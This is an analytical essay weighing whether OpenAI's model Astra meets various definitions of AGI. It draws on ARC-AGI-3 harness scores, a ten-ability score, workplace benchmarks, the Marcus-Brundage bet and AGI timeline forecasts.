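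ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A game takes many separate requests to the model, and the harnesses differ in what they carry over between requests. The standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes and discards its earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the older parts of long conversations. OpenAI designed both features for general use.

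Losing its reasoning seems to have held Astra back. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. On games it solved in both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same rules again. Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness with reasoning off, twice its score there at low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the notes, which this harness keeps.

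OpenAI had found the same effect in July with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The standard harness is the better one for comparing models, because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. The widely shared comparison, which also appears in OpenAI's launch table, sets Astra's 99.9% on the other harness against Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

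There is a good case for using the adapter when comparing Astra with people, because a person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago and would do badly with only notes to rely on. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra falls well short of that standard.

Some critics saw the changes in Astra's published scores as a bad sign. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft announcement gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers attributed such changes to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best score. In this case, the choice of effort level is a simpler explanation. ARC Prize's results include both figures, one at maximum effort and one at high effort, and OpenAI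 states that it reports the best score at any effort. This practice makes a model look slightly better, but the 1.3-point difference doesn't matter here.

### Did Astra learn as efficiently as a person?

Running in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

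Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It recorded the games in its own compact shorthand, in which "retract10 to 2" meant shortening one mechanism to a length of two. In a third harness, where ARC Prize let it run code, it built small programs for each game. For the maze, it wrote one to find routes, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world like these, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" in a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

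This is strong evidence of efficient learning within the games, but Chollet's definition also depends on what a system already knew. ARC Prize starts counting actions when a game begins, so the score doesn't account for practice on similar games during training. Outsiders don't know how much of that practice Astra had. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, objects more generally to how much training models need. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less.

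ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The benchmark's games have fixed rules, respond in the same way every time, and have a definite goal. Many human skills, such as running a meeting or raising a child, lack these features. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures one specific part of general intelligence. He said he would be very surprised if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

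### Ten abilities and one score

A definition of AGI based on breadth needs many kinds of test. Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten abilities in their definition from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
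|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, which many informal tests examine, but scored zero for storing long-term memories. A new colleague who is told on Monday how the office files its invoices will usually still know on Friday, but a language model doesn't change as a result of its conversations. Software can save notes and put them back into the prompt, which helps in practice, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a way of hiding the weakness.

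*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that basing the list on an existing theory fixes its structure in advance, so nobody can drop the abilities a model turns out to lack. But choosing the weights and adapting the tests to machines were new decisions that the older research can't justify. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the list also leaves out six physical or sensory abilities that are in the theory, including touch, smell and physical coordination.

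Equal weights are hard to defend as a measure of distance. If we double the weights of GPT-5's three best abilities, its total rises from 57% to 66%. If we double those of its three worst, it falls to 49%. The choice to add the scores matters even more. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ together and takes the tenth root:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

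Multiplying the scores gives zero if any one of them is zero, so GPT-5 would be no closer to AGI than GPT-4. That seems too harsh, but adding the scores lets excellent mathematics make up for having no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) looks for a measure between these extremes that penalises uneven scores.

AGI requires a score of 100%, so a system must get full marks in every ability, however the abilities are weighted. The weights affect only how close an incomplete system appears to be to AGI.

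The paper came out eleven months before Astra, so it doesn't include a score for the model. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would beat GPT-5 at reasoning about new problems. The evidence on working memory is less clear. Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8% on OpenAI's test of finding particular passages in very long texts, but Live Science reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than Sol at reasoning over long documents. OpenAI has given Astra a way to keep searchable notes during long programming jobs, but these would probably not earn it any of the missing ten points because they are a substitute for storing memories.

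### Abilities that few benchmarks cover

A score can also look too high because the tests leave things out. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (by Mineault, Griffiths and Escola) argues that current models are weak in several abilities that companies seldom test:

- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking;
- cognitive flexibility, which includes dropping an approach that isn't working;
- lifelong learning;
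- abductive reasoning, or coming up with an explanation for something puzzling;
- social and common-sense reasoning;
- emotional intelligence.

The proposed cause is that models learn mostly from what people write, which contains the results of thinking but little of the thinking itself. An article about a discovery, for example, may leave out the three ideas its author tried and abandoned. Companies also improve the abilities they test, and Mineault and colleagues found that few of the tests accompanying the launches of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 covered the missing ones.

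Their main example is a request for a web page for practising three chess endgames. The models they tried wrote the difficult parts competently, including a board with draggable pieces, but usually supplied positions that the rules of chess don't allow. Claude Code had access to a chess library that could have checked the positions, but it kept using its failing approach. A beginner might struggle to write the page but would at least check that the exercises worked.

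The paper also compares models' 80% and 50% time horizons. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the ratio of the two is

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

The ratio is 0.04 for people, while Mineault and colleagues put it at about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, with little change over time. People's success rate therefore falls much more slowly than models' as tasks get longer, which Mineault and colleagues attribute to people's ability to notice mistakes and recover from them. The ratio for models may be less stable than they found, because METR's original horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 give 0.09.

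The researchers didn't test Astra, and they say the chess example may already be out of date. Some of Astra's results bear on the same abilities. Doing well on ARC-AGI-3 takes some flexibility, because a player has to guess the rules and revise those guesses when they fail. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra's rate of false claims was 4.2%, against 12.2% for Sol. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis found a fall from 92% to 51% on its own test. Astra therefore seems better than Sol at recognising what it doesn't know, though still not good at it. OpenAI's launch results include almost nothing on social reasoning or emotional intelligence, which supports the complaint about testing but doesn't show that Astra lacks those abilities.

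### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company's launch results include several tests that resemble office work:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks in real software) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench (business processes with many steps) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
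| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% (Claude Fable 5) |

Astra leads on all four and more than doubles its predecessor's score on AutomationBench. It also takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with Sol's 75. It still failed most of the business processes. OpenAI's table also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether Astra outperforms people. An experienced office worker might score 95% on AutomationBench, or 40% if the tasks involve a lot of unfamiliar software.

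Independent tests were less favourable. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as Sol and lower than Claude Fable 5.1's. On its version of GDPval, a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier position. Live Science also reports that Astra cost about 75% more per task than Sol on the general index, because OpenAI had raised the price per token to two and a half times Sol's. Cost matters under an economic definition of AGI because employers compare it with a worker's wage.

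There is little evidence from workplaces so far. The customers quoted in OpenAI's announcement praise Astra, but OpenAI chose them. Broader studies mostly cover earlier models, and they suggest that gains on separate tasks don't easily lead to finished products or profits. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40% of large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

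OpenAI has since begun testing everyday tasks too. Lebanon24's *أوبن إيه آي تطوّر قدرات الذكاء الاصطناعي لإنجاز المهام اليومية*, which relays a CNN report from November, gives Astra's scores as 93.1% for finding a kindergarten after moving house, 98% for organising volunteers before a flood, and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent newly diagnosed with diabetes. These skills are useful, but the figures come from OpenAI's own test, and people do most such work unpaid. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation, told Information Age that the Charter's definition contains a value judgement, because wages and institutions determine which work counts as economically valuable.

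In early November, Altman himself claimed less than the Charter requires. Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* quotes him as saying that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts of" white-collar jobs. Doing many parts of a job is different from doing the whole job better than a person, especially if someone still has to assign the parts, check them and put them together. The Charter's definition also requires "highly autonomous" systems, but Astra waits for the user's input on consequential decisions, which OpenAI's announcement presents as a strength. This design is sensible, but it leaves part of the work to the user. On the public evidence, Astra doesn't meet the Charter's definition.

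### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus judged Astra by a list of tasks instead. He had drawn it up with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, for a bet they made in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe tasks at three levels:

- Ordinary adults: follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
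- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description.
- The most accomplished people: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

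Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI. Marcus is a sceptic, and the judges of the bet might be more generous. They may consider several AI systems and allow up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so AI could do better under the bet than Astra does in an ordinary chat. But the criteria are stricter than they look. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to learning new video games, for example, but its small abstract games are far from "almost any" game on sale. Claude's translation of Bun ran to far more than 10,000 lines, but it started from existing code and contained at least 19 bugs.

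Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and the required score supports this. A system that did everything on the list except the books, the screenplays and the discoveries would complete only seven tasks. To reach eight, it would have to match prizewinners in at least one of those fields, which hardly any person could do. Forrester also notes that Marcus helped develop the ten-ability definition but used the harder list when he answered Huang. Brundage could lose the bet even if a system matched a well-educated adult on every ability in that definition.

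In early 2025, the 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus' prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025.

### The case that AGI arrived years ago

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks the announcement came late. He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, and he made the case again to Musser after Astra's launch. He distinguishes generality from level of ability. The first large language models were poor at many things, but they could do tasks nobody had trained them for, and users could give them an open-ended range of tasks. On this view, those models were general from the start and have since become more capable.

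The strength of this argument is that the standard stays the same after a machine meets it. A person who is mediocre at everything is still generally intelligent, so a machine shouldn't have to be excellent. The argument also fits the finding that models' scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together.

However, this argument shows only that language models are general, not that they are as capable as people. Each of the main definitions also requires a level of ability, such as that of a well-educated adult, a paid worker or a human learner. ELIZA also accepted any message a user typed, so the argument depends on how well the system handles open-ended requests. GPT-4's total of 27% suggests that early models did well on only part of the range of human abilities. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that he could do everything Astra does, though more slowly,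 and that it lacks a creative spark.

Arguing that today's models are AGI requires a definition that specifies how capable an AI must be. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November essay by the business professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, used a definition that requires AI to match most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. Mollick tried Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks he made up. From a single prompt, it turned a small keyboard with a few lights into a game console and wrote six games for it, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for the conversion. When told to launch a business that would make $20,000 in a year, it considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to cities, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues.

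He concluded that the model is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people at important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, so a model could be "almost" AGI by his definition and still be far from meeting the Charter's. Such tests are also hard to judge. The business plan may look thorough when the model writes it, but finding out whether it earns $20,000 takes a year.

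OpenAI's leaders continued to make large claims through the autumn. In November, according to Daily Sabah, Altman said that AI was now "mostly smarter" than the brightest scientists. In December he said that the next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), but he offered no test of either claim.

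An essay that OpenAI published on 30 November did propose a measure, though as a basis for safety rules rather than as a definition of AGI. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. This is precise and hard to influence with a pleasant manner, but it has no obvious human level. People don't read in tokens, and a person who predicts the next word badly may still be very good at their job.

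### How many years away?

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events. In a copy of the Metaculus question list from 26 July 2026, the website's users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first "general AI system" in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). The experts' median year for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100.

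| Forecast | What the system must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Pass a Turing test, a test of pronouns that need common sense, and a school mathematics exam, and explore an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" | Pass a two-hour Turing test against skilled questioners, answer exam questions, write programs, and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
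| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The two Metaculus dates are the clearest evidence that the definition of AGI affects forecasts. Similar numbers of users answered both questions, and the date for the harder definition is about four years later. Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The institute's two groups had the same definition, but their medians are three years apart.

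That leaves a gap of about 17 years between Metaculus's harder question and the experts' median, which differ in both definition and forecasters. If the choice of forecasters mattered as little as it did within the institute's survey, the definition would account for most of the gap. But Metaculus users choose which questions to answer and may be more optimistic about AI than either of the institute's groups, so the definition's share of the gap can't be calculated exactly.

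There is good reason to think that "every occupation" pushes the date back a long way. Suppose there are 200 such occupations and, by some year, AI has a 99% chance of having passed the standard in each one. If the chances were independent, the probability that it had passed in all of them would be

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

The chances actually rise together, so the true probability would be higher, but the date would still depend on the slowest occupation. Metaculus's definition is harder to meet in one respect, because assembling a model car takes a robot, which the institute's definition doesn't require.

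The institute's dates look earlier than they are because they assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only later. Waiting for a majority of experts to agree may also add some years, judging by the arguments over Astra.

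All these forecasts came before Astra. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The ten-ability score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029, much earlier than the forecasts. But this assumes that every point is equally easy to gain. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so their scores don't indicate when a model will get all ten of those points.
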